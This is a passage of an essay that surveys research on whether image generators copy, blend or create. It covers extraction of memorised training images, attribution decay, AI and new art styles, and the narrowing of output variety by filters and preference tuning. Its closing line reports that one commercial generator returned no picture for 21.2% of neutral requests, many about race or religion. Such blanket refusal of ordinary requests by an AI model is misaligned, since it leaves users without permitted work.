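The theorems also do not cover going past the outermost training points. In the two-point case, every new point lands between −1 and +1. When Chen trained networks on points around a circle, the new points fell along nearly straight lines between neighbours and formed a polygon. Chen reasonably calls this gap-filling the simplest form of meaningful creativity, but it is also what critics mean by blending. Showing that generators go beyond the limits of their training data requires different evidence.

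### When generators do copy

If perfect training leads to copying, a network that learns some images too well should reproduce them. To look for such cases, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise should give different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical.

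"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images, including company logos and a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, extracted from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. That is very few for 175 million attempts, especially as the researchers started with the images most likely to be copied. But their strict definition of copying did not count a recognisable new picture of Barack Obama, because no single training photograph matched it closely, and it would probably miss a picture that repeated a painter's composition in different colours.

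Researchers now distinguish verbatim copying from template memorisation, in which a composition recurs while some of its details change. According to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), verbatim copying is much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data. Partial copying is harder to eliminate. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced certain images whole but still produced recognisable fragments, such as a person in a particular pose. The researchers could match these fragments to source images they had already identified using an older model.

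Some generated pictures are copies of training images, and others contain pieces of them large enough to recognise. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* notes that no single theory yet predicts when a given model will memorise. An artist who wants to know whether a result is new has to search for earlier pictures like it, and even a careful search may miss one.

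### Painting without paintings

Researchers can also test the objection by keeping art out of the training data. If a generator can only blend human art, a model trained without any should not be able to produce an image that looks like a painting.

Abrahamsen and Yao built a program with a simulated paintbrush. One network turns a photograph into brushstrokes, and another tries to reconstruct the photograph from the painting. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction accurate. The researchers limit how many numbers can describe the strokes, so the program can't print the photograph dot by dot and has to find strokes that capture the subject within that limit. They trained it on their own photographs, and it painted a dandelion and a pigeon in a loose, simplified style that nobody had specified.

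In their second method, the user adds another photograph as inspiration. The program transfers that photograph's visual texture to the subject and then paints the result, so different inspiration photographs produce different paintings of the same subject.

Abrahamsen and Yao present this as a test of the widespread assumption that AI can only interpolate between human creations. They show that it is false for image-making programs in general. But people still supplied the idea of a brush, the limit on strokes and the principle that a viewer should be able to work out what a painting depicts, all of which owe something to the history of painting. The program is also very different from a text-to-image model, so it is weak evidence about what Midjourney does. It is also an open question whether the unfamiliar look of the program's images amounts to a new style.

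In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) used a model much closer to the commercial ones. They took a large collection of photographs, removed pictures whose captions or contents suggested art, and trained a text-to-image model from scratch on the remaining 9.1 million. To process prompts, they chose a language model trained only on text, which may have mentioned that Van Gogh painted sunflowers but could not include images of the paintings.

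They then fine-tuned the model separately for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 of the artist's paintings. Forty-two online participants compared the fine-tuned model's pictures with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which got only the artist's name as a prompt. The participants judged the photograph-trained model's picture closer to the artist's style 76% of the time.

This comparison somewhat favors the photograph-trained model, because Stable Diffusion had no examples to work from. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion reference paintings through StyleAligned, a technique that borrows a style without further training, people chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time. StyleAligned also worked much worse on the photograph-trained model than on Stable Diffusion, scoring 0.22 against 0.47 on a measure of style similarity. Training on a lot of art evidently helps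 a model pick up a style from a reference.

In a sample of 10,000 photographs that passed the filter, about 70 still contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. None contained a painting, but a sample of that size can't rule out a couple of thousand paintings among all 9.1 million images. Still, that is far less art than the 191 million art images that Ren and colleagues estimate were in Stable Diffusion's training data.

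Much of what a generator needs to make a convincing painting therefore seems to come from photographs. When the researchers traced a picture in the style of Matisse back to its most influential training images, the top five were all photographs. But for a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all Picasso's own works.

That difference matters for Mike Loukides's proposed test, which is to get a Picasso out of a generator trained only on art up to 1900. Ren and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a generator could learn Cubism from a couple of dozen examples. It doesn't suggest that the generator could have produced the first Cubist painting, because their model needed Picasso's paintings as examples before it could imitate him.

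### Removing one artist at a time

In a study published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford asked how much a generated picture would change if one artist's work had not been in the training data.

Retraining the model without a particular artist's work would be very expensive to repeat for hundreds of artists. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes an alternative, a "diffusion ensemble" of many smaller networks, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an artist, the researchers switch off every network trained on that artist's work. The remaining networks form a model that was never trained on it.

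In one demonstration, they trained a model on public-domain works by 744 artists and generated a picture, then produced the versions that would have resulted from leaving out each artist in turn. Dai told The Art Newspaper that when the training set is large, removing any single piece of data does not significantly alter the image (*‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz, 2026).

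Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. They measured it as the distance between the original picture and the alternative version that differed most from it, which is the largest effect any one removal could have. Across 24 ensembles, trained on 256 to more than 160,000 images, this distance shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. For illustration, if the distance were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, going from 256 to 160,000 would cut it to one twenty-fifth.

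They also ruled out several alternative explanations. Switching off networks might itself have produced the effect, so they trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, and the effect remained. Removing one artist from a bigger collection also removes a smaller share of it, so they tried removing a fixed share. The influence still declined, which simple dilution can't explain. A likelier reason is redundancy, since whatever one artist contributes to a large collection is usually available from somebody else.

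This finding may not apply to commercial generators, which train on far more images than Dai and Gifford's largest ensemble did and aren't built as ensembles. It also concerns typical pictures, whereas a generated copy of the Ann Graham Lotz portrait would presumably change a great deal if every copy of that portrait were removed from the training data.

Attribution decay is evidence against copying from a particular source, but it doesn't show that a picture is new. Gifford's inference that these models are creative and not "simply copying what they are fed" therefore doesn't follow from the experiment. A model could still produce a generic picture of a sunset over the sea after any one photographer's work was removed from its training data, because thousands of people have taken almost the same picture. Clichés are probably among the hardest pictures to attribute to anyone.

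### What if the *Mona Lisa* had never existed?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, criticises this kind of experiment in *Style-Aware Generative Models*. If someone removed the *Mona Lisa* from a training set but left in its parodies, a user could probably still get something very similar by asking for the Simpsons version of the *Mona Lisa* as Leonardo da Vinci would have painted it. The experiment would correctly show that the painting was redundant as training data, but not that it was unimportant to the result. Judging its importance would mean asking what the generator would be like if Leonardo had never painted it and the parodies therefore did not exist either.

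The same problem arises when researchers remove all of an artist's work. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) illustrates attribution decay by suggesting that a generated image might still resemble a Picasso even with all of Picasso's work removed. If so, the resemblance would come mostly from people who had learned from him. Dai accepts a version of this point. When Yavuz asked about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*, Dai replied that a generator might still make something like it if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the training data.

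Branwen suggests an experiment to address the better question. Researchers would train an embedding on the dates and appearance of artworks and use it to estimate which works influenced which. They would then delete a painting and everything descended from it, and train a new generator on what was left. He presents this as speculation, and it would be hard to do well. Similar pictures don't always influence each other, as when two people independently think of the same *Mona Lisa* parody. A very influential painting might also have so many descendants that deleting them would remove much of Western art, so Branwen suggests reducing the weight of distant descendants instead of deleting them.

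Dai and Gifford's result is still useful for its original purpose of finding out whether a picture depends on a particular item in the training data. This matters in copyright disputes, although whether developers should ask artists for permission or pay them is a separate issue. The result can't measure how much an artist influenced a generator indirectly, through other people's work.

It also doesn't measure how much a generator depends on artists as a group. Dai told Yavuz that if every artist withdrew their work, the model "wouldn't exist". That is slightly too strong, because Ren and colleagues built a working model almost entirely from photographs, though it could not imitate Matisse's style until they trained it on his paintings. A generator can depend on artists collectively even if it would work without any particular one, just as a candidate who wins an election by a million votes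 needs supporters but would have won without any one of them.

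## Can a generator start a new style?

Mike Loukides's test is whether a generator trained only on art up to 1900 could produce a Picasso. It raises the questions of whether the generator could output a picture that looks Cubist and whether anyone would have recognised that picture as worth developing.

RealClearScience's *Could Artificial Intelligence Have Invented Cubism?* gives a sceptical answer. It distinguishes breakthroughs, which enlarge a field, from "break-withs", which abandon one of its central ideas. Quantum mechanics, for example, abandoned the idea that energy is continuous, and the article argues that no machine could have made that break by analysing physics from before 1900. By the same reasoning, AI that learns from past art can make only pastiche.

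But Max Planck also had only existing physics to work from. He introduced energy quanta in 1900 because accepted theory did not fit measurements of heat radiation. Similarly, the media theorist Lev Manovich (2023) points out in *'Make it New'* that modern artists rejected the dominant high art of their time but borrowed heavily from elsewhere. Van Gogh drew on Japanese prints, Picasso on African sculpture and Malevich on Russian icons. Some of the sources of Cubism were therefore available in 1900, though African sculpture would probably have been missing from the training data of a generator trained only on what European museums then classed as art.

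### Getting the picture out

Gwern Branwen argues in *Style-Aware Generative Models* that current generators can in some sense produce every possible style because, given the right internal code, they can closely reproduce nearly any picture. If so, the difficulty is finding that code. With a generator in 1900, a user could have asked for a violin seen from the front and the side at once, broken into flat grey and brown facets. But a user who could write that prompt would already have had much of the idea of Cubism, and anyone else would have needed a generator that departs from known styles without being told how.

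In *CAN* (2017), Elgammal, Liu and colleagues tried to build a generator that could start a new style, several years before diffusion models became popular. Their Creative Adversarial Network consists of a generator and a discriminator trained against each other. The discriminator learns from 75,753 paintings in 25 labelled styles, both to tell paintings from generated images and to identify a painting's style. The generator receives only random numbers as input, never paintings. It scores well when the discriminator classifies its image as art but can't identify the style, ideally giving each of the 25 styles a probability of 4%.

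This design follows a theory by the psychologist Colin Martindale. He argued that audiences get used to the art around them, so artists must keep making their work more stimulating, but only slightly, because too much novelty puts people off.

Elgammal and colleagues asked online participants whether an artist or a computer had made each picture. In the second experiment, participants first answered five other questions about each picture, and the ordinary network produced larger images than it had in the first.

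| Share of answers crediting an artist | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 85% |
| Creative Adversarial Network | 53% | 75% |
| Works shown at the Art Basel fair in 2016 | 41% | 48% |
| Ordinary network without style training | 35% | 65% |

People judged the network's pictures to be human work more often than they did art from a leading contemporary fair. This doesn't make the pictures original because, as the researchers acknowledged, a program that copied human art perfectly would score even higher. In a more relevant experiment, art history students compared the network's pictures with those of a version that learned about styles but got no reward for ambiguity. They chose the ambiguous pictures as more novel 59% of the time, a modest advantage.

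One picture that fits no existing style doesn't start a new one. A style needs many pictures that share a look, and the network was rewarded for each picture separately. The network also didn't test the Cubism question, because its training data included more than 2,500 Cubist paintings.

### Mistakes and new styles

In *AI Art Neural Constellation*, Khan, Kim, Elgammal and colleagues compared 3,200 generated works with 6,000 human works from the eleventh to twentieth centuries, taken from the online collection WikiArt. They trained eight models on WikiArt, including versions of the Creative Adversarial Network and an early diffusion model, and took 400 pictures from each. Another network scored every picture on 15 visual concepts, such as "flat", "distorted" and "geometric". The generated works leaned towards modern art, but none went beyond the most extreme human works on any concept.

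In the embedding computed by CLIP, however, about a third of the generated works were outliers, meaning that they were further from the nearest human works than about 95% of human works are from one another. That share is a poor guide to what the models usually produce, because the researchers deliberately included many pictures that were unusually far from human art and many that were unusually close.

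The landscapes and geometric abstractions resembled human art. The clearest outliers showed towers, faces and bodies that were recognisable but twisted or incomplete. Khan and colleagues call this a new artistic style, but suspect it came from the technical limits of the older models. In their survey, people liked deformed portraits least.

Picasso's 1910 portraits, with their faces broken into facets, would also have looked like failures to most people ten years earlier. Picasso and Braque had reasons for painting that way and kept developing the style, and other painters then took it up. The generators had no such reasons for distorting faces. Some artists, including Mario Klingemann, made work from the distorted faces that models of that generation produced, but most developers treated the distortions as faults, and newer models produce far fewer of them.

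Manovich thinks this tendency to correct the unusual is built into generators. In *A Medium That Thinks* (spring 2026), he calls generative AI "anti-avant-garde". Avant-garde artists tried to make familiar things strange, whereas a model learns how things normally look and behave and tends to return to that. He finds it easy to get a melting clock in a desert, because the model has learned clocks and deserts well and only has to combine them, but harder to get a cat chasing a dog, because that reverses how the animals are expected to behave.

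Manovich also finds the models' images aesthetically conservative. Their idealised light, correct anatomy and polished surfaces remind him of paintings from the nineteenth-century Paris Salon, the official exhibition whose standards the Impressionists rejected. Citing Boden, he calls this "bounded creativity", meaning variation within existing constraints. He uses the term for a limit on machines, whereas the bounded-creativity argument starts from limits on people.

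His evidence is his own experience and some well-chosen examples, and he expects some of the properties he describes to fade as models improve. He also writes that no earlier medium for making images offered so many degrees of freedom. Both claims can be true, since a generator may be able to produce a huge range of pictures and still mostly produce conventional ones. The pull towards convention would probably have been stronger for the imaginary generator of 1900. If its developers had tuned it on the preferences of people who went to exhibitions, they would have pushed it towards the Salon and away from anything like Cubism.

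Manovich doubts that people should expect a visual revolution from AI. He argues that contemporary artists have accepted that many styles coexist and no longer expect one movement to overthrow another. He may be right, but this makes the bounded-creativity argument less ambitious, because a generator that adds to existing styles without starting new ones extends art much less than Cubism did.

### Styles without names

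A generator might produce a new look without anyone making use of it. Branwen wrote about this problem in 2022 in *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?*, when OpenAI's DALL·E 2 was the leading generator. He identified four obstacles:

- Nobody can ask for a new style by name, because it has no name. Online captions teach a model what "Impressionism" looks like, but very few pictures have captions announcing a style that has never existed before.
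- It will rarely appear by chance. The model favours plausible pictures, and a new style is by definition missing from its training data. Branwen guessed that one might turn up once in millions or billions of pictures.
- People probably won't recognise it. If Impressionism had never existed and van Gogh's *Starry Night* appeared on a user's screen, Branwen thinks she would find it weirdly blobby and generate something else.
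- Someone who did like it could not easily use it again. DALL·E 2 could make variations on a picture, but these mixed its style with its subject and details.

Branwen blamed the interface more than the model. He thought the model represented styles separately from objects and colours, but that users had no direct way to access them.

Human styles usually start without names too. "Impressionism" comes from a hostile review of an 1874 exhibition, and Monet and his friends had already been painting that way for years. They didn't need the word, because a painter who likes the look of one canvas can make another like it. Users of DALL·E 2 had no equivalent way to repeat a look they couldn't name.

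Branwen's example of a possible nameless style is Loab, a character the artist Steph Maj Swanson reported finding in April 2022. Swanson asked a text-to-image model for the opposite of Marlon Brando and got a skyline logo reading "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson then asked for the opposite of the logo and got several pictures of the same haggard older woman with red cheeks. When Swanson combined these pictures with others, the results often showed the woman or had the same atmosphere of horror and gore. This reportedly happened even after several generations of images in which she was no longer visible.

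Nobody knew a prompt that would produce Loab. Swanson gave her that name, the pictures went viral, and Branwen noted that later models might learn the name from the online discussion. Loab may be more a character than a style, but she shows how something without a name in one model could become an ordinary prompt in the next.

### What later tools changed

Users can now do much of what Branwen said they couldn't. Midjourney's *Style Reference* describes a tool that applies the colours, medium, texture and lighting of an existing picture to a new subject. Users can also type the numeric code for a style in the company's library, ask for a random one, or mix several. They can browse the codes other users like best. However, an update in 2025 changed what some of the older codes produce.

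Fine-tuning is another way to reuse a style. Manovich describes how the artist Lev Pereulkov trained Stable Diffusion further on 40 paintings by nonconformist Soviet artists, using his own caption for each. The same method would work on 40 generated pictures that someone had chosen for their shared look.

A new style's lack of a name can even help. Manovich notes that asking for "Hokusai" often adds waves or Mount Fuji, whatever subject the user wanted, because the model associates the artist's name with what he painted. This happens less often when the user supplies a Hokusai picture as a style reference.

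In *A Style is Worth One Code*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) published an open system that turns numbers into styles. A network first learns to describe an image's style with 196 entries from a codebook of 1,024, so that images in the same style get similar descriptions. A second network learns which sequences of entries go together, much as a language model learns which words do. The user's number fixes the random choice of the first entry, and the second network fills in the rest. An image generator then draws any subject in the style the sequence describes. The same number always gives the same sequence, so people can share a style by sharing its number.

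Getting unusual styles still took deliberate effort. Some codebook entries were much more common than others, and sequences made only from the common ones gave pictures with no particular style. Most numbers led to photorealistic pictures unless a correction made the common entries less likely. This supports Branwen's view that a generator will seldom produce anything far from the ordinary without guidance.

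Liu and colleagues call their styles novel, but their diversity score measures how much the styles differ from one another, not how much they differ from styles people already use. Because the system learned from existing images, a numerical code might produce a familiar poster style. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that finding an artistically interesting style still means searching at random through a vast number of codes.

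The tools have therefore largely solved the problems of naming and reusing styles, and they make unusual looks easier to come across, but recognition for a new style remains difficult. A gallery sorted by popularity helps people find styles that others already like, so it would have done little for the early Impressionists. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) notes that their work was controversial at the time and is now among the most reproduced fine art in the West.

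### Shrimp Jesus

Branwen returned to the subject in *Style-Aware Generative Models* (2026) with a more demanding definition. He argues that a style belongs to a particular time and combines images and techniques with names, rivalries, institutions, and the artists and audiences who adopt it. A generator can produce the images without the other parts.

A picture's originality depends partly on when it was made. Researchers writing in The Conversation describe an algorithm that scores the creativity of paintings, which they tested by changing the paintings' dates. Cubist works scored much higher when dated to around 1600, while Neoclassical works gained little. But a Cubist picture painted in 1600 would probably have baffled everyone and had no followers. On Branwen's definition, it would have been very original without starting a style.

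Branwen's main example from AI is "Shrimp Jesus", the popular name for a kind of bizarre, glossy religious picture that spread on Facebook. He attributes the style to DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, and thinks it arose by accident when preference training caused mode collapse. People later looked at the many similar pictures and named the style. In his view, DALL·E 3 could not invent a response to Shrimp Jesus once people got bored with it.

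The idea for Shrimp Jesus, however, seems to have come from a person. According to Scripps News, Max Arrington, a North Carolina artist, drew Shrimp Jesus as a joke before the AI versions spread. The generator may have added the glossy finish.

People could also earn money by making more of these pictures. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* reports that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images, and that the creators learned their methods from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. Gizmodo adds that some posted dozens of images a day using tools such as Microsoft's AI Image Creator. Researchers at Stanford and Georgetown found that Facebook's recommendation system showed the pictures to people who hadn't asked for them, according to 404 Media's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam*. So Shrimp Jesus did have institutional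 support and an audience, but they came from Facebook's payments and recommendations rather than from galleries.

Branwen's point about boredom is stronger. An image model doesn't change as it is used, so making a thousand pictures of shrimp has no effect on the model. In Martindale's theory, boredom is the main reason art changes, and here only the viewers can get bored. A person who is tired of glossy pictures can ask for something rough and badly lit, but that reaction is hers, not the model's. A program could imitate boredom by keeping a record of earlier pictures and avoiding anything similar, though the results might not be interesting.

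### Forecasting the next movement

Branwen thinks the embedding he proposes for tracing influence between artworks could also help a model invent styles. Training would pull together works made at about the same time and push apart works from distant periods, even if they look similar. He hopes the works would then form something like a family tree, with each near its likely influences and descendants. Researchers could fit an explicit tree to the result, retrain the embedding on distances along the tree, and repeat.

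To invent a style, the program would start from an existing one, such as Shrimp Jesus in 2023, and move forward in time, mostly in small steps with an occasional large jump. Some pictures would build on Shrimp Jesus and others would break from it. Branwen also imagines simulated artists with memories, tastes and rivals, and simulated critics who choose which works influence the next round. A cluster of pictures that lasted long enough would get a name.

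Branwen reports no experiments with any of this. One difficulty is that works from the same year may have little in common. Gérôme's polished scenes and Monet's harbour views date from the same decade, but Monet was working against the kind of painting Gérôme represented. Another is that art has only one history, so the only way to check whether an imagined successor to Impressionism is plausible is to ask people who already know what came next.

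Lisi, Malekzadeh and colleagues (2019) had already tried a simpler approach in *Modeling and Forecasting Art Movements with CGANs*. They took about 58,000 paintings from 20 Western movements, from the Early Renaissance to Minimalism, and trained networks to reduce each painting to 100 numbers describing its content and style. They averaged these numbers for each movement, extended the trend by one step and generated pictures to match.

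They then compared the forecast with Post-Minimalism, which they had left out of the training data. The forecast was 11.8 units from the average Post-Minimalist work, while Minimalism, the last movement in the training data, was 22.8 units away. The result was similar for New Casualism, another recent movement.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only 20 movements to learn from, the forecast was almost entirely a straight line. Many Minimalist paintings are a single flat colour, so Minimalism may be unusually far from every other movement, which would make it an easy baseline to beat. When the researchers used a more basic network to describe the paintings, the forecast was no closer to Post-Minimalism than Minimalism was.

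Someone could test the Cubism question with the same method by stopping the data at 1900, which would leave ten movements. A straight line through them would probably extend existing trends, such as looser brushwork. Lisi and colleagues found that periods of gradual change alternated with sharper breaks, and a straight line can't predict a break. Branwen suggests a related test that stops the data at 1850 and measures whether Impressionism or Cubism was the bigger surprise.

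### Who starts a style?

If a style exists only once people have named it, adopted it and reacted to it, then no generator can start one alone, but a person using a generator can. In *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?*, Branwen jokes that DALL·E can't take credit, get paid or ally itself with gallerists, but adds that a human artist can do all this with its pictures. For example, someone could find an unusual style code, make 200 pictures with it, write a manifesto and persuade other artists to join in.

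This supports the weak version of the bounded-creativity argument, that generators let more people realise their ideas, because founding a movement no longer requires somebody in the group who can make the pictures. It doesn't support the strong version, that generators lead to works nobody would otherwise have made. Artists could found a movement on drawings in blue ballpoint pen if enough people took it seriously, so the adoption of a look doesn't show whether people needed a machine to find it.

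The social definition also leaves out part of what happened with Cubism. Picasso painted *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* in 1907 and didn't show it publicly until 1916. By that definition, there was no Cubist style in 1907, only an extraordinary picture that puzzled most of the friends who saw it. The strong version concerns whether a generator could lead someone to make a picture like that one.

Researchers could look for such cases by taking the style codes that users like best and searching for the closest earlier human art. If they found a close match, the generator would have revived or popularised an existing look. If they found none, and artists went on to develop the look in their own work, the generator would have supplied a look that people had not, though the person who noticed it would still deserve credit for starting the style.

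## Why do generated images so often look alike?

When asked for a table, an image generator usually draws a wooden one, though it can draw a glass one on request. This matters for the bounded-creativity argument because a generator's wide range helps only people who get it to produce less common images.

In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what generators can draw and what they draw by default. They gave each model plain prompts, such as "A table in a living room", and checked how evenly the pictures covered the possible colours, materials and other attributes. Then they added one attribute to the prompt, such as metal, and checked whether it appeared. Plain prompts for an airplane nearly always gave passenger jets, and those for a bird gave perched birds. The same models could often draw a military plane or a bird in flight when asked.

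### Uneven training data

Part of the explanation is that the training pictures are uneven too. Teotia and colleagues examined a model trained on a known collection of about 12 million captioned web pictures. For each object, they compared how strongly an attribute dominated the training pictures and the generated ones, and found a correlation of 0.85. For example, ceramic bowls were common in both sets and wooden bowls were rare in both. But flying birds seldom appeared in the output even though they were fairly common in the training data, so adding more pictures of something won't always make a generator show it unprompted.

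Developers can make the data more uneven by filtering it. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) studied the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores pictures for beauty. Developers used it to select training pictures for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues ran it on about 330,000 artworks from WikiArt and the Metropolitan Museum of Art and counted how many scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality.

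| Works in WikiArt | Number | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |
| Abstract paintings by all artists | 4,968 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard both painted nostalgic street scenes of Paris. None of the 13,054 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum's Islamic art department scored as high as 6.5. Some of the low scores may be because many museum pictures show objects such as bowls and carvings, and the predictor seems to give higher scores to flat, figurative art. Taylor and colleagues found that most of the ratings used to train it came from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) quotes their suggestion that the predictor is really "a measure of photorealism".

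The early Stable Diffusion models used a lower cut-off of 5, which most of the Picassos pass and about half of the abstract paintings fail, so the filter reduced the amount of abstract art without eliminating it. Nobody outside the companies knows how much current generators rely on similar filters, but *On Machines, Users, and the Politics of Visual Style in AI-generated Images* (2026) argues that photorealism has become the dominant AI style.

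### Guidance and preference tuning

A model that copied the proportions in its training data would still draw some glass tables. High guidance makes them rarer because it multiplies the advantage of whatever fits the prompt best. Teotia and colleagues tested one model at several guidance settings. Raising guidance from 2 to 7.5 lowered the model's score for unprompted variety from 0.839 to 0.802, where 1 means perfectly even coverage, and raised its score for producing requested attributes from 0.261 to 0.315. Most of each change came between 2 and 5.

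Tuning on human preferences can reduce variety much more. Cohen (2022) argued in *What AI Tells Us About Art* that generators are built to meet people's expectations, whereas the best art often confronts them. Preference tuning explicitly trains generators to please people.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer glossy portraits and 40% prefer grainy ones. A scoring model that learns from their choices will give glossy portraits the higher average score. If developers then tune a generator only to raise its score, it does best by making every portrait glossy, even though 40% of the raters prefer grainy ones. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) derives the general result that when the scoring model judges each picture without comparing it with the generator's other pictures, the generator eventually produces only the kind with the highest average score.

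Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The share of each kind of picture then ends up proportional to

original share × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If two kinds start out equally common and their scores differ by 0.1, a β of 0.05 makes the favourite about 7 times as common as the other. At 0.02 it is about 148 times as common, so even a slight average preference can come close to eliminating the alternative.

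In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of tuning the open generator FLUX, using the same scoring model each time. They then gave the tuned generators 800 prompts that named different artistic styles and measured how many of those styles the pictures covered.

| Tuning method | Coverage of artistic styles |
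|---|---|
| No further tuning | 0.179 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 |
| SRPO | 0.234 |
| D²-Align, the researchers' own method | 0.253 |

Flow-GRPO removed about three quarters of the coverage. The prompts named the styles, so the tuned generator was failing to follow instructions rather than just choosing a default style. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO also gave nearly identical faces to people the prompts described differently, and repeated one look when asked for black and white.

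The scoring model was biased towards smooth, glossy pictures. D²-Align estimates that bias and corrects for it before tuning the generator. Chen and colleagues designed both the test and the winning method, so their result calls for some caution. But SRPO, which came from another group, also increased coverage. Preference tuning therefore doesn't have to make pictures more alike.

### What generators add to short prompts

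The prompt "a person" leaves age, sex, clothes and setting open, so the generator has to supply them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes 3,200 pictures made from four such prompts with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. More than 96% of the people looked white with both models, but Google's model produced more women and OpenAI's produced more men. A bias that all web pictures share can't explain the opposite results for gender, but the training data may have differed, or the companies may have tuned their models differently.

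Image models can also default to one country when a prompt names none. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared pictures of six countries from five open models with pictures from prompts that named no country. The unspecified pictures were most like those of the United States, with a similarity of 0.892 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix of pictures. The pictures of China and Korea were almost as similar to each other, at 0.888, so the models also blurred the differences between neighbouring countries. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) noticed the same American default when they asked for a "standard breakfast" and nearly always got North American bacon and eggs.

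Naming a country in a prompt can replace one cliché with another. Many commercial generators use a language model to rewrite the prompt before generating an image, usually without showing the user the new version. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 280 everyday prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5, first in English without a location, then in 31 combinations of place and local language.

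The rewritten prompts for the United States were closest to those with no location. Rewriting added snow, pine and birch to Finnish prompts, even when they were about advertising or politics, and pyramids and hieroglyphs to Egyptian ones. At least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77–96% of the rewritten prompts for Swiss and Nordic settings.

To find out whether the rewriting caused the clichés, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts themselves. Kangaroos and the outback stood out in the pictures of Australia only when the prompt had been rewritten, and the same was true of pubs and cobblestones in the pictures of the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception, since the generators produced bindis and curry even from the original prompts. The main test covered only four English-speaking settings,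 though a smaller test on Switzerland had similar results.

People who ask for something strange may also get a default image. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examines the recurring pictures that Midjourney produces when a prompt is vague or contains something it hasn't learned. The paper proposes that these pictures are more common with "creative" prompts meant to depart from the usual, which would give some of the most adventurous users the least varied images. It also predicts that default images will become rarer as models learn more words.

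### Have newer generators lost variety?

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found a large decline in thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. They had each model make 500 pictures of each of 200 things, such as a goldfish or a teapot, using only the name as the prompt. They trained a classifier on each model's pictures and tested it on real photographs. If a generator drew teapots only in profile against a plain wall, its classifier would miss many real teapots.

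| Source of training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% |
| FLUX-dev (2024) | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised 97.9% of the model's new pictures, so it had learned its task well, but from a narrow set of examples. Newer models often centre the object against a plain or blurred background. High guidance can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the researchers kept guidance at 2. Poor texture explains part of it, so the drop in accuracy overstates the loss of variety.

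Google DeepMind researchers found the opposite trend, with newer models tending to produce more varied images. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed people two sets of eight pictures and asked which set varied more in a named respect, such as the colour of the apples. Of the five models tested, the newer Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not beat any of the others. Google had an interest in Imagen's success, but Flux, a competitor's model, did equally well.

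These findings are compatible. A generator could draw apples in more colours than its predecessor while always placing them in the middle of a blurred kitchen. The raters in the Google study judged one attribute at a time, whereas any kind of narrowness hurts a classifier's performance. The Google study also left out Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 2022 model that did best in the classifier test. "Variety" can also be a vague term. In the Google study's pilot, with sets of four pictures, people gave the expected answer 82.5% of the time when they knew which attribute to judge, and only 30% when they didn't.

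Teotia and colleagues found a small trade-off between following the prompt and producing varied images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced requested attributes more reliably than the much smaller Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.374 against 0.299), but its images were slightly less varied by default (0.799 against 0.815).

Newer commercial models still produce stereotyped pictures. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used an AI model to rate stereotyping in pictures generated from neutral prompts, on a scale of 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures and had the highest stereotype score of four generators, 3.49. Google's Nano Banana 2 matched the prompt almost as often and had the lowest score, 3.16. However, it returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, many of them about race or religion.

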